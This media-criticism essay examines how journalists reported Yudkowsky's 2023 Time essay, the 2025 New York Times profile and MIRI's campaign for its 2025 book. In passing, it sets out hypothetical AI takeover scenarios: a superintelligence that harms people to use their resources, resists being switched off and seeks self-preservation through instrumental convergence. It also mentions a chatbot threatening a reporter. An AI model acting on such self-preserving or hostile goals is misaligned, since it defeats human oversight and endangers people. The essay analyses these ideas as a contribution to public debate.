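Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 1,100 people signed it on the first day, 29 March 2023, including Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky did not sign, and he explained why that evening on Time's website. The next afternoon a reporter quoted him to the White House press secretary, and a day later Vice portrayed him as preferring nuclear war to AI. Journalists writing about MIRI had previously visited it or interviewed its staff, but this time they mostly relied on what its founder had written.

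### The argument in Time

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) calls the six-month pause better than nothing. The open letter proposing the pause focused on AI that could compete with humans, but he was worried about AI smarter than humans. He writes that nobody can calculate in advance what happens once AI reaches that level, and that a laboratory might pass it without noticing.

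Yudkowsky argues that by default such an AI would not do what people want or care about them. He thinks engineers could in principle make an AI care, but that nobody currently knows how. An AI that doesn't care could harm people without hating them, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". People would lose a conflict with it, much as a ten-year-old loses to a strong chess program. It wouldn't stay confined to computers for long, since some laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them.

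Yudkowsky argued that engineers usually learn from failures, but that nobody would survive a failure to make superintelligence safe. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach GPT-4, and he thought the safety work could reasonably take at least half that long. He saw no plan for doing it. OpenAI intended to have a future AI solve the alignment problem, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

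The weakest step in the essay's argument is the claim that a powerful AI would not care about people. Yudkowsky supports it mainly by saying that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers. This is a good reason to think that nobody could check an AI's goals, but a poorer one for expecting the goals to be deadly. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, showed the essay to four friends from outside the field and described their reactions in a thread that shared its title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone. Another found the essay overwrought and saw gaps in the argument. Both still wanted more caution. Four friends are a tiny sample, but the complaint is fair, and a few sentences on why a machine might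 resist being switched off would have helped.

Yudkowsky complained in 2001 that McCullagh wrote too much about him, but he included personal material in his Time essay. He quotes an email from his partner about a child called Nina, who had just lost a tooth, and writes of the grief of thinking that she won't get a chance to grow up. He doesn't mention MIRI, which is named only in Time's note about the author.

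### What the airstrike sentence depends on

Yudkowsky asks for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improve. International agreements would stop the work from moving elsewhere.

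In the famous sentence that follows, Yudkowsky writes that if intelligence shows "a country outside the agreement" building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He is describing a future in which a group of countries has already agreed to the moratorium and another country has stayed out and been found building a cluster, so he isn't asking anyone to bomb a data centre in 2023.

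In the next paragraph he writes that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than "preventing a full nuclear exchange". He adds that allied nuclear powers should be willing "to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Many journalists quoted this passage together with the one about an airstrike in the paragraph before it.

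### A trade magazine and a White House briefing

Sebastian Moss put Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes in the headline of his DatacenterDynamics article, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, an understandable choice for a magazine whose readers run data centres. He quotes the whole passage on the moratorium, including the words about a country outside the agreement, so a reader who finishes the article knows the circumstances in which Yudkowsky proposed a strike. He leaves out the sentences about nuclear exchange. His one real mistake is reporting that Yudkowsky blamed OpenAI's secrecy for making it hard to tell how close disaster was. In Time, Yudkowsky complains that nobody can interpret these systems, including the people who build them, and a more open company wouldn't solve that.

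Other outlets shortened the sentence. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity", which omitted the agreement. Futurism mentioned "future anti-AI sanctions" and quoted the condition, but its headline, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, presented a conditional willingness to bomb as a call to bomb. The Latin Times kept the nuclear clause and reported that Yudkowsky considered a shutdown more important than "preventing a full nuclear exchange". Business Insider led with "shut it all down".

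At the White House press briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News told Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, that "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" predicted that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development. He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript at the American Presidency Project records laughter. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. He did not mention airstrikes. Jean-Pierre answered that the government had a "comprehensive process" for dealing with AI and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

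Doocy quoted Yudkowsky accurately, except that he dropped the words "most likely" and changed the condition from building a superhuman AI under present circumstances to not pausing. This hardly misrepresents Yudkowsky, who says much the same without hedging at the end of his essay. Doocy's follow-up question was more misleading. He asked whether President Biden worried that AI "could become self-aware", which would have led viewers to picture a machine like those in films, though Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depended on whether AI is conscious.

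Reporters then wrote about the laughter. Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023) appeared in The Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a "Robot Apocalypse". Fox News, Doocy's own network, treated the essay more seriously. Its *White House responds to concerns about AI development* restored the qualifier "most likely" and explained how Yudkowsky's proposal differed from the open letter.

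### Vice, Ferguson and The New Yorker

Matthew Gault wrote the harshest version, Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. He quotes the airstrike and nuclear passages with their conditions intact, but then misdescribes them. He writes that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. Yudkowsky proposed that the alliance bomb a data centre and accept that a nuclear-armed opponent might retaliate, not that it make a nuclear threat itself.

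The headline is closer to the original than that sentence. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, and he believed that building superhuman AI under present conditions would cause extinction. Someone who holds both views would choose nuclear war over building such an AI. But many readers would take "advanced AI" to mean a better version of ChatGPT, and they could not tell from the headline that Yudkowsky was comparing nuclear war with the death of everyone.

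Gault also made the serious objection that nuclear weapons exist and people have seen what they do, while the AI Yudkowsky feared was hypothetical. He expected any strike by the United States or China on the other's territory to start a war. He agreed with the researcher Timnit Gebru that current systems were "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without a mind behind them. He was more worried about scams and about police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. The "stochastic parrots" objection is weaker than the rest, because Yudkowsky was writing about future systems and said that GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness.

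Gault then brought up what he called Yudkowsky's "previous claim to fame". A forum user had once imagined a future superintelligence that tortures everyone who did not help to create it, an idea known as Roko's Basilisk. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and later explained that the post had shocked him because he thought such an idea could harm the people who read it. The episode reveals something about his temperament but is irrelevant to the essay's proposals on treaties and data centres.

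The historian Niall Ferguson took Yudkowsky's side in his Bloomberg column of 9 April, *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (2023), but left out the airstrike. Bloomberg's subheading, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Will AI Be The Death Of Me?* (2023), said that the Cassandras "have a very good point". Ferguson quotes the prediction that everyone will die and reports the call for a worldwide moratorium, but widens it from large training runs to "the development of AI". He attributes Yudkowsky's disagreement with the open letter to doubt that governments could devise a regulatory framework within six months, whereas Yudkowsky thought the safety research itself might take thirty years.

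By leaving out the airstrike, Ferguson made Yudkowsky sound more moderate but also weakened his case. Ferguson compares the moratorium to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear research under international control, which failed when the Soviet Union refused to join. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes for countries that refuse to join. Ferguson could have called that answer reckless, but he doesn't tell his readers that Yudkowsky had an answer to this problem.

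Ferguson gave space to several critics, including the founder of a machine-tool firm, who called Yudkowsky and his allies "hardline anti-AI cultists", and the chief executive of The Atlantic, who had used AI to make a picture book for his nine-year-old. He also pointed out that most of AI's defenders had money in it. He later offered his own alternative to the nuclear analogy, that AI was an alien intelligence, although Yudkowsky had asked readers in Time to picture "an entire alien civilization". Ferguson's own fear was that people would use chatbots to drive one another mad.

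Matthew Hutson's New Yorker article "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?", published on 16 May, explains more of the reasoning than the others do. Hutson describes an old experiment in which people sat in a room filling with smoke and mostly failed to report it because nobody else seemed worried. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would give no clear alarm before it was too late, and Hutson adds that no company or country would want to stop alone. He then writes that Yudkowsky wanted people to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre "even at the risk of sparking" a "full nuclear exchange". Hutson keeps the point about willingness and, unlike Gault, describes nuclear war as a risk, but he leaves out the agreement. He also changes the size of the risk. Yudkowsky had written "some risk of nuclear exchange", and Hutson took the word "full" from his sentence about priorities.

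### Were the headlines fair?

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter on 30 and 31 March that he had not proposed nuclear strikes and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that an alliance should destroy the data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said the alliance should announce this well in advance, because vagueness about what would provoke a war had helped to start both world wars. He defended his bluntness by arguing that all law ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who hides the force a policy needs misleads readers about what the policy involves. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal, and he expected everyone to die.

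Yudkowsky's denial that he called for nuclear strikes holds up, since the essay doesn't propose any. He has a weaker case against the headlines about bombing. If honesty requires a writer to say that his policy could involve bombing, he can hardly object when an editor puts the bombing in a headline, though he could fairly ask the editor to include its purpose.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom shared his worry, argued over whether "enforcement" was the right word. One pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries whether or not they had signed, and concluded, "That is not a treaty enforcement mechanism." Another answered that a country openly making biological weapons could expect a forceful response even if it had never signed the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any bombing. Yudkowsky agreed with the first reader that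 treaties usually bind only their signatories and called his proposal extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq as a precedent. A reader added Israel's 2007 strike in Syria, and someone else replied that in both cases a nuclear power had hit a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents therefore show little about an attack on China or the United States, the case that worried Gault.

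One commenter wrote that if the chance of AI killing everyone was below 20 percent, as the commenter believed, the plan was "absolutely insane". The percentage alone doesn't show this. If, to invent some figures, a strike would reliably stop a project with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction and had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the strike would still be the smaller risk. The commenter's conclusion also depends on believing that bombing China would make nuclear war very likely, or that it would not stop the AI for long. The commenter held the first belief, as did Gault. Yudkowsky hoped that the great powers would be on the same side, and in his example Britain, the United States and China together face down Russia.

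Other readers feared that the essay would drive people away from the whole subject. They had little evidence either way, though Ferguson's column suggests that a respectable commentator could read the essay and become more worried about AI. MIRI remained associated with the airstrike remark. Reviewers raised it again when the 2025 book appeared, and Soares told The Spectator that states should back a treaty with military force.

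### An expert from the institute

Yudkowsky was already appearing on podcasts, a "media tour" as Dan Shipper called it in Every's *A Primer on AI Doom for People Who Don't Yet Wear Fedoras*. Shipper introduced him as "the fedora-wearing AI researcher" and, unusually, wrote of the "lawful destruction" of data centres, taking Yudkowsky's side of the argument about force with the word "lawful". Moss repeated from a podcast that Yudkowsky had cried all night when OpenAI began.

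The table shows how writers introduced Yudkowsky and MIRI that spring.

| Writer or outlet | Yudkowsky | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Time's author note | decision theorist, "widely regarded as a founder of the field" | the place where he "leads research" |
| Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* | same wording as Time | the place where he is "lead researcher" |
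| DatacenterDynamics | "leading" AI safety researcher | the place where he is a research fellow |
| Peter Doocy | an unnamed "expert" | name only |
| Vice | "AI theorist" | not mentioned |
| Ferguson | leader of MIRI | "a nonprofit in Berkeley, California" |
| Matthew Hutson | researcher | "in the Bay Area" |

Sathian had visited MIRI's office in 2016, but in the spring of 2023 reporters mostly mentioned MIRI after Yudkowsky's name, to show that he was an expert. MIRI's leaders had chosen its name because it was bland, and this now helped reporters. If Doocy had introduced his quotation at the briefing as coming from "an expert from the Singularity Institute", people would have laughed. Nobody in the table explained what research MIRI did, who paid for it, or that Soares had already judged its latest research push largely a failure.

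Ferguson wrongly wrote that Yudkowsky led MIRI, whose executive director was Soares. The articles by Moss, Gault and Ferguson do not mention Soares or any other colleague of Yudkowsky's, so readers could not tell from them whether the airstrike proposal was MIRI's policy or only Yudkowsky's opinion. In January 2024 MIRI made a worldwide halt its own goal, which brought its position closer to his.

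On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". His despair was real, though the date made the post look like a joke. He proposed judging a project by how much it improved the odds of survival, however poor they were, rather than by whether it would save the world. Doubling a tiny chance of survival would earn one point of dignity. He meant this as a reason to keep working, and in the questions and answers at the end he warned readers against reckless schemes. In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cited those answers to argue that supporting a treaty backed by force did not justify other extreme acts.

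The post's title alone suggests that MIRI had given up, which makes it a strong opening for an article. Kraus (2025) begins with the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, his review of the 2025 book for the legal website Lawfare. He quotes its claim that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem" and notes that the post was "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. By the time he wrote, MIRI was running a public campaign, which would be odd for an organization that had given up.

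In September 2023 Time put Yudkowsky on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. The list also included Sam Altman, who had tweeted in February that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up the field. Time had published the essay that made Yudkowsky famous outside the field, so it was partly recognizing influence it had helped create. The list gave later reporters a way to introduce him without relying on his schooling, his fan fiction or a professor's opinion.

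## The New York Times profile of September 2025

After Time named Yudkowsky one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2023, reporters had a conventional way to introduce him. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, instead used religious terms in his profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). It appeared on 12 September, four days before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*, which has 47 paragraphs and changes some of the wording.

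Roose writes that Yudkowsky resisted the profile at first because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He gave in partly because he hoped that talking about his fears would persuade others to help. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly argues that the only question that matters in reviewing the book is whether its central claim is correct.

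### Twenty years of warnings

Roose opens with his first meeting with Yudkowsky, who told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. "I didn't take it personally," Roose writes. He then calls Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher", who has spent two decades telling anyone who will listen that building powerful AI is a terrible idea.

The two-decade figure is only partly right, because in 2005 Yudkowsky still intended to build a friendly superintelligence, as Roose acknowledges later in the profile. Yudkowsky's public call for a worldwide shutdown came in 2023. The New Statesman (2025) divides his thinking into three stages: delight at the prospect of superhuman intelligence, then a belief that people could align it, then doom. Arc illustrates the first stage with the "Us or Them" line that Wired News had quoted, and dates it to 1998.

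Roose covers Yudkowsky's early life briefly, writing that he grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems. Ben Goertzel, who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalls that he "seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough" to create artificial general intelligence. Roose introduces Goertzel as an AI researcher and doesn't mention that he was once the institute's director of research.

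Roose rests his case for taking Yudkowsky seriously on Yudkowsky's influence. He reports that Altman credited Yudkowsky with a "critical" part in the founding of OpenAI and thought he might merit a Nobel Peace Prize. He leaves out Altman's reason, that Yudkowsky had sped up AI, so a barbed remark reads like a tribute. Roose also credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. His best evidence is that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career.

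*The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a hostile review of the book in The Spectator, cites the same links to DeepMind and OpenAI as reasons readers can't simply ignore Yudkowsky. But the links show only that people who build AI listened to him, and those people mostly rejected his conclusion. The links also support the charge that he hastened what he now opposes. Roose writes that Google owes some of its success in AI to Yudkowsky, but doesn't report asking Yudkowsky whether he regrets it. Transformer's *Book Review* makes the point more directly, saying that his warnings about the power of AI proved "intoxicating".

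Roose does not say who funds MIRI. He mentions Thiel as DeepMind's first major investor but not as a past donor to the institute. The omission matters more because the article calls the founder a preacher, so readers may assume that his followers fund him. MIRI's biggest known funder was a foundation, Open Philanthropy.

### Three ideas in three paragraphs

Roose explains the argument through three ideas and gives each a paragraph. The first is orthogonality, the claim that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI would not automatically become kinder as it became smarter. His explanation of it is clear and accurate. The third, the intelligence explosion, gets one sentence.

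Roose describes the second, instrumental convergence, as the idea that a powerful AI with a goal could adopt strategies that end up harming people. He leaves out the main point, which Omohundro made at the 2007 Summit, that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to keep running and gather resources. Without it, Roose's example of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips looks like the result of one foolish order. Roose adds that Yudkowsky considers the paperclip story a misunderstanding of one of his ideas, but doesn't explain what people misunderstood.

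Roose also leaves out the step that connects these ideas to the systems companies now build. thezvi's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* quotes a summary of the book by the economist Robin Hanson, who disagrees with it. In Hanson's summary, the book argues that evolution shaped humans, yet nobody could easily have predicted from it that they would like sucralose or sex with contraception. In the same way, an AI's makers can learn little from its training about what it will want once it is much more powerful. Hanson thinks this goes too far, since they can surely learn something. Roose mentions only that companies don't really understand their models or know how to control them, so readers of the profile can't weigh this disagreement.

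In DT Next's version, five of the 47 paragraphs state or explain the case that superintelligence would be deadly, and two more contain Roose's one challenge to it and Yudkowsky's reply. Those seven paragraphs are 15 percent of the total, compared with three of 37, or 8 percent, in the 2001 Wired News article. Roose, who had months to understand the idea compared with McCullagh's one day, gave it nearly twice the share.

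Roose objected that researchers have made progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which might give people better ways to control them. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. This is a poor reply because Roose had asked about control, and engineers could be getting better at that even if the theories are all correct. The comparison is also weak because people have seen many rocks fall, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

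Roose then asked whether Yudkowsky should worry as much about present harms, such as lost jobs and chatbot users who become delusional. Yudkowsky said some of these harms were real but compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. He argued that nobody would have wanted Szilard to spend his time on the Radium Girls, the factory workers poisoned by the paint they used on watch dials. He also agreed that AI could make a great tutor and help discover drugs, benefits that a shutdown would delay, but asked, "Is that worth exterminating all life on Earth?" Both answers are convincing to someone who already thinks the danger is real, but Roose gave only three paragraphs to the argument that it is.

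### The reporter as skeptic

McCullagh's skeptics were all academics, namely an unnamed researcher, Alon Halevy and the philosopher John Searle. Roose quotes no skeptical scientist and raises the objections himself. This let him put them to Yudkowsky in person and print the replies, a clear advantage over McCullagh's article, in which Halevy and Searle have no exchange with Yudkowsky. But Roose is a columnist, and he calls his own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, between 5 and 10 percent, "vibes-based".

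He calls this estimate tame, but in most industries a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe would be a scandal, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is smaller than the word "preacher" makes it seem. He says alignment is not a lost cause, but his only evidence is progress in interpretability. His other reasons are political. The Trump administration wanted to accelerate AI, "doomer" had become an insult in Washington, and hundreds of millions of people would go on using products like ChatGPT with no clear sign of disaster. These are good reasons to expect governments won't stop AI, but they have no bearing on whether governments should.

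Public opinion has since shifted somewhat. In November 2026 Roose discussed an election in which, as NPR (2026) reported, voters across the United States approved bans or restrictions on data centres. Local objections to data centres fall far short of support for an international treaty, but they suggest that AI's benefits now seem less obvious to voters than Roose expected.

Roose also rejects bombing data centres when rogue nations threaten to build superhuman AI "in violation of international agreements". He includes the condition that several headlines had dropped in 2023, but misstates it slightly. Yudkowsky wrote about a country that had not signed the agreement and so could not violate it.

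Roose describes Yudkowsky's appearance late in the profile. For the book tour, Yudkowsky had trimmed a beard of "rabbinical length" and swapped his golden top hat for a plain newsboy cap, which he drily attributed to "observer feedback". Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, had joked in Astral Codex Ten that nobody could talk one member of MIRI out of his "sparkly top hat". Yudkowsky had also withdrawn an erotic fantasy novel from Amazon after a fan warned that it might put readers off.

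Roose quotes Soares, MIRI's president, once, joking that Yudkowsky wrote 300 percent of the book and that Soares wrote another "negative 200%". Roose doesn't describe what anyone else at MIRI does.

He ends by giving the two writers some credit for stating their views openly when others offer "mealy-mouthed pablum" about benefits and risks. MIRI makes a similar claim for itself. When Alexander was giving out grants and asked why he should fund MIRI instead of better-connected groups, it answered "moral clarity". The profile closes with Yudkowsky, who would count the book a success if it helped bring about a treaty and anything less as a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

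### What a prophet knows

The word "prophet" appears in the headline but not in the article's text as DT Next printed it. Roose writes "preacher", mentions Yudkowsky's "followers" and describes Rationalism as a movement "or a religion, depending on whom you ask". He has written a book about evangelical Christianity, as jasmi.news' *media training (ft. kevin roose)* mentions, so he has some experience with religious language. The title of the podcast on which he discussed the 2026 election, *Machine Gods*, applies such language to the builders of AI too.

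The word "prophet" suggests someone who claims knowledge by revelation, which other people can test only by waiting, and "preacher" suggests someone whose audience mostly takes his doctrine on trust. But Yudkowsky's argument has premises that a reader could examine and reject, such as the off-switch problem's assumption that an AI will behave like a maximizer.

Some facts invite the comparison. Yudkowsky is almost certain of disaster, he asks people to join a cause, and some of them have changed careers because of what he wrote. Matthew Yglesias, a political writer who recommended the book, said he did not find "the 0% odds of survival to be credible". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and liked the book very much, also thinks 98 percent is an extreme level of confidence, though less absurd than 2 percent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people worried about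 AI have a central figure but no standard argument to answer. They are not neutral, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world, but a movement organized around a person looks more like a sect than a scientific field does.

Roose strengthens the resemblance by mistakenly writing that Yudkowsky was shifting his focus to helping people accept their fate when he announced "death with dignity" in a 2022 post. Yudkowsky meant the post as a reason to keep working.

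The comparison should also have led Roose to check Yudkowsky's past predictions. He writes that Yudkowsky once predicted the arrival of superhuman AI with mathematical precision, but he gives no dates and doesn't say that any of them passed. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity around 2008. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". These failed predictions are the strongest evidence for the headline, but the article omits them. The Guardian's reviewer adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

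Yudkowsky told Roose that he no longer sees the point of giving dates or probabilities of everyone dying. "Stop making up these numbers," he said. Roose presents this as a change in how Yudkowsky talks, but doesn't ask whether he still holds the 99.5 percent estimate. Declining to name a date is reasonable for someone who thinks an event is likely but doesn't know when it will happen, though it also means that he can't be proved wrong when a particular year passes without it.

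Roose also doesn't mention how much power Yudkowsky's old plan to build a superintelligence would have given him. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, raised this in October 2026 on Liron Shapira's podcast, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* She said Yudkowsky had wanted MIRI's team to make an AI and then carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to prevent a catastrophe, and had never reflected on whether this was acceptable. She called it a coup. Shapira thought Yudkowsky would have involved more people as the project got closer. Either way, Roose could have asked Yudkowsky who had given him the authority, which would have been a harder question than any in the profile.

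Lawfare repeated the label, crediting the Times, and The Spectator called Yudkowsky "the leading prophet of AI doom".

### Reactions

Hanson thought Roose could have made the profile more interesting. Mowshowitz agreed, calling it a basic recitation of mostly accurate facts with little new for his regular readers. He still considered "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith" a great result for a New York Times profile. Both men had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years, so they had less need than a newcomer for the explanations it left out.

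Yglesias was more interested in what had become of the people Yudkowsky influenced. He wrote that most leading laboratories are run by people who once agreed that they should proceed with caution but gave in to personal rivalry and commercial competition.

Yudkowsky came closest to answering on the day of publication, on the Times podcast that Roose hosted with Casey Newton. According to a summary of Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), he was asked about critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismiss the worry about AI as an "apocalypse cult". He replied that they have no technical plan for controlling a superintelligence and avoid the technical argument because they can't win it. This is a fair challenge to Andreessen, though the lack of a plan doesn't prove that disaster will follow. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building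 AI too fast*, published by Semafor the same day, Albergotti (2025) quotes him accepting that he might put some people off, but saying that "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening."

Yudkowsky also answered one of Roose's questions more fully on the podcast. In the profile, Roose asks whether he worries that his followers might turn to violence, hunger strikes or other extreme acts. Yudkowsky replies that humanity is more likely to die of doing too little than too much, and that it would be foolish to stop discussing the threat because somebody might twist his words. He doesn't condemn violence in the passage, but on Hard Fork he advised strongly against it, saying that attacks on individual researchers would not prevent a worldwide catastrophe and could hinder a treaty.

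In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI, discussed the attack with the investor Steven Balik in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*. Shapira said that the attacker had joined PauseAI's online forum and written about 30 messages, and that when he talked of taking matters into his own hands, other members told him that this was not what they did. Balik called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", citing the sentence about airstrikes in Yudkowsky's Time article. That sentence is about what governments should do to enforce a treaty.

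## The 2025 book campaign and its reviewers

Roose's profile appeared in the middle of a publicity campaign MIRI had been preparing for about eighteen months. MIRI wanted its case for a worldwide halt to reach people who didn't already read Yudkowsky online, and it needed a book from a large commercial publisher to do that. Little, Brown published the book. Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* described a text of about 60,000 words for a broad audience, half the length of the treatise Yudkowsky drafted in 2001.

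### A publicist, a billboard and a media kit

On the day the book came out, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) thanked a publicist, DEY, and the web developers at Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong. MIRI's own communications staff had about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The employee who wrote the post said the project had used up "approximately all of my life force" over six months.

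Journalists could download MIRI's *Media Kit*, which contains portraits of both men, short biographies, the book's covers and a page of quotations. MIRI gave up its copyright in the photographs and graphics, so magazines could print them without asking or paying. According to their file names, several other files are advertisements in different sizes to run on the website of Semafor, a news company, and one is the final design for a "skyway" billboard in San Francisco, where many of the people building AI would drive past it.

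Semafor, which ran advertisements for the book, also interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares for an article published four days before the book came out. News organizations usually keep advertising and reporting separate, so the advertisements are not evidence that the interview was a favour. But some readers may have seen the book advertised in Semafor before reading about it there as news.

### Sixteen endorsements

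The media kit prints praise from sixteen people. Four had held senior posts in American defence or security, including Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the president, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre. The list also includes three entertainers (the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo and the musician Grimes) and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The only professors of computer science are Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, and Bart Selman of Cornell University.

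These choices suit a campaign for a treaty, since officials like Wolfsthal would have to negotiate and enforce one. They are less useful to a reader who wants to know whether the argument about AI is correct. Wolfsthal does call the case that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity "compelling". Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that readers needn't agree with the predictions to find the book worthwhile. Shanahan wrote that he was skeptical that the current path would end in extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination. MIRI printed his doubt in full, which was honest and probably good publicity, because a skeptic's praise is more persuasive than an ally's.

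The media kit quotes Bengio less carefully. In the release-day version, he calls the book a "thought-provoking scenario" of how the risks of AI "could" transform the world. The media kit omits that sentence but keeps the next one, about risks and questions that people must not overlook. The omission makes Bengio sound closer to Yudkowsky's near-certainty than he was.

The kit also leaves out some connections. It introduces Max Tegmark, who called the book the most important of the decade, as a professor of physics without mentioning that he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. The release-day post identifies Vitalik Buterin as a co-founder of Ethereum and Jaan Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype, but Buterin had also given MIRI money and Tallinn had advised it. Book publishers routinely collect praise from friends, but a reporter who treated every endorser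 as independent would have overestimated the book's outside support.

### Filling one week's sales

Bestseller lists count all advance orders in the week a book goes on sale, so four months of orders can count as one week's sales. MIRI built much of the campaign around this rule. Anyone who ordered early could attend an online conversation on 10 August between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and a later session with both of the book's authors. In its July 2025 newsletter, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI also invited graphic designers to compete to make the advertisements.

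Sympathetic writers passed on the request to preorder the book. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had read a draft, told readers in his blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that early orders would improve the book's chance of making the bestseller lists. Scott Alexander relayed announcements from the book's team. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee posting as peterbarnett (2025) told the Effective Altruism Forum that the book was more measured than Yudkowsky's other writing, which he understood some people found off-putting or arrogant. On release day MIRI suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents.

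The campaign succeeded in getting the book onto The New York Times's nonfiction list, where it reached number seven. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that it had also reached number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books, and number two in Britain. MIRI (2026) told supporters that without their help the book might never have appeared on the Times list. The ranking is therefore good evidence that MIRI had loyal, well-organized readers, but weaker evidence that the book reached many new ones. MIRI's account of the book's success does not include the number of copies sold.

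### The argument under review

Yudkowsky and Soares start with how companies make AI, which they describe as "grown, not crafted". Engineers run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. They don't write its behaviour line by line, so when a chatbot threatens a reporter, nobody can find the faulty line and correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things. Lawfare's review quotes their example of Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They say a program that behaves like this "wants" to win, whatever is going on inside it. But they also say that trainers can't choose exactly what a mind will want, and they compare training to evolution, which left people craving ice cream and Doritos. The rest of their argument is the one in Yudkowsky's Time essay,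 in which such an AI takes what people need and wins the conflict.

Defining "wanting" by behaviour makes it easy to accept that training produces wants, but a critic can still ask why those wants would extend beyond the task. Stockfish wants to win in this sense, yet it has never tried to stop anyone closing the program. The authors' best answer is that businesses are already trying to build agents that pursue goals on their own, because such agents could be useful and profitable.

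Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times of London, accepted almost all of the book's case. He could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicted and hoped the authors were wrong. Paul Wood went further in The Spectator and drew a political conclusion, writing that humanity could still save itself if enough people understood the danger and decided to end the "suicide race". He said readers should consider the book's arguments "while we still can".

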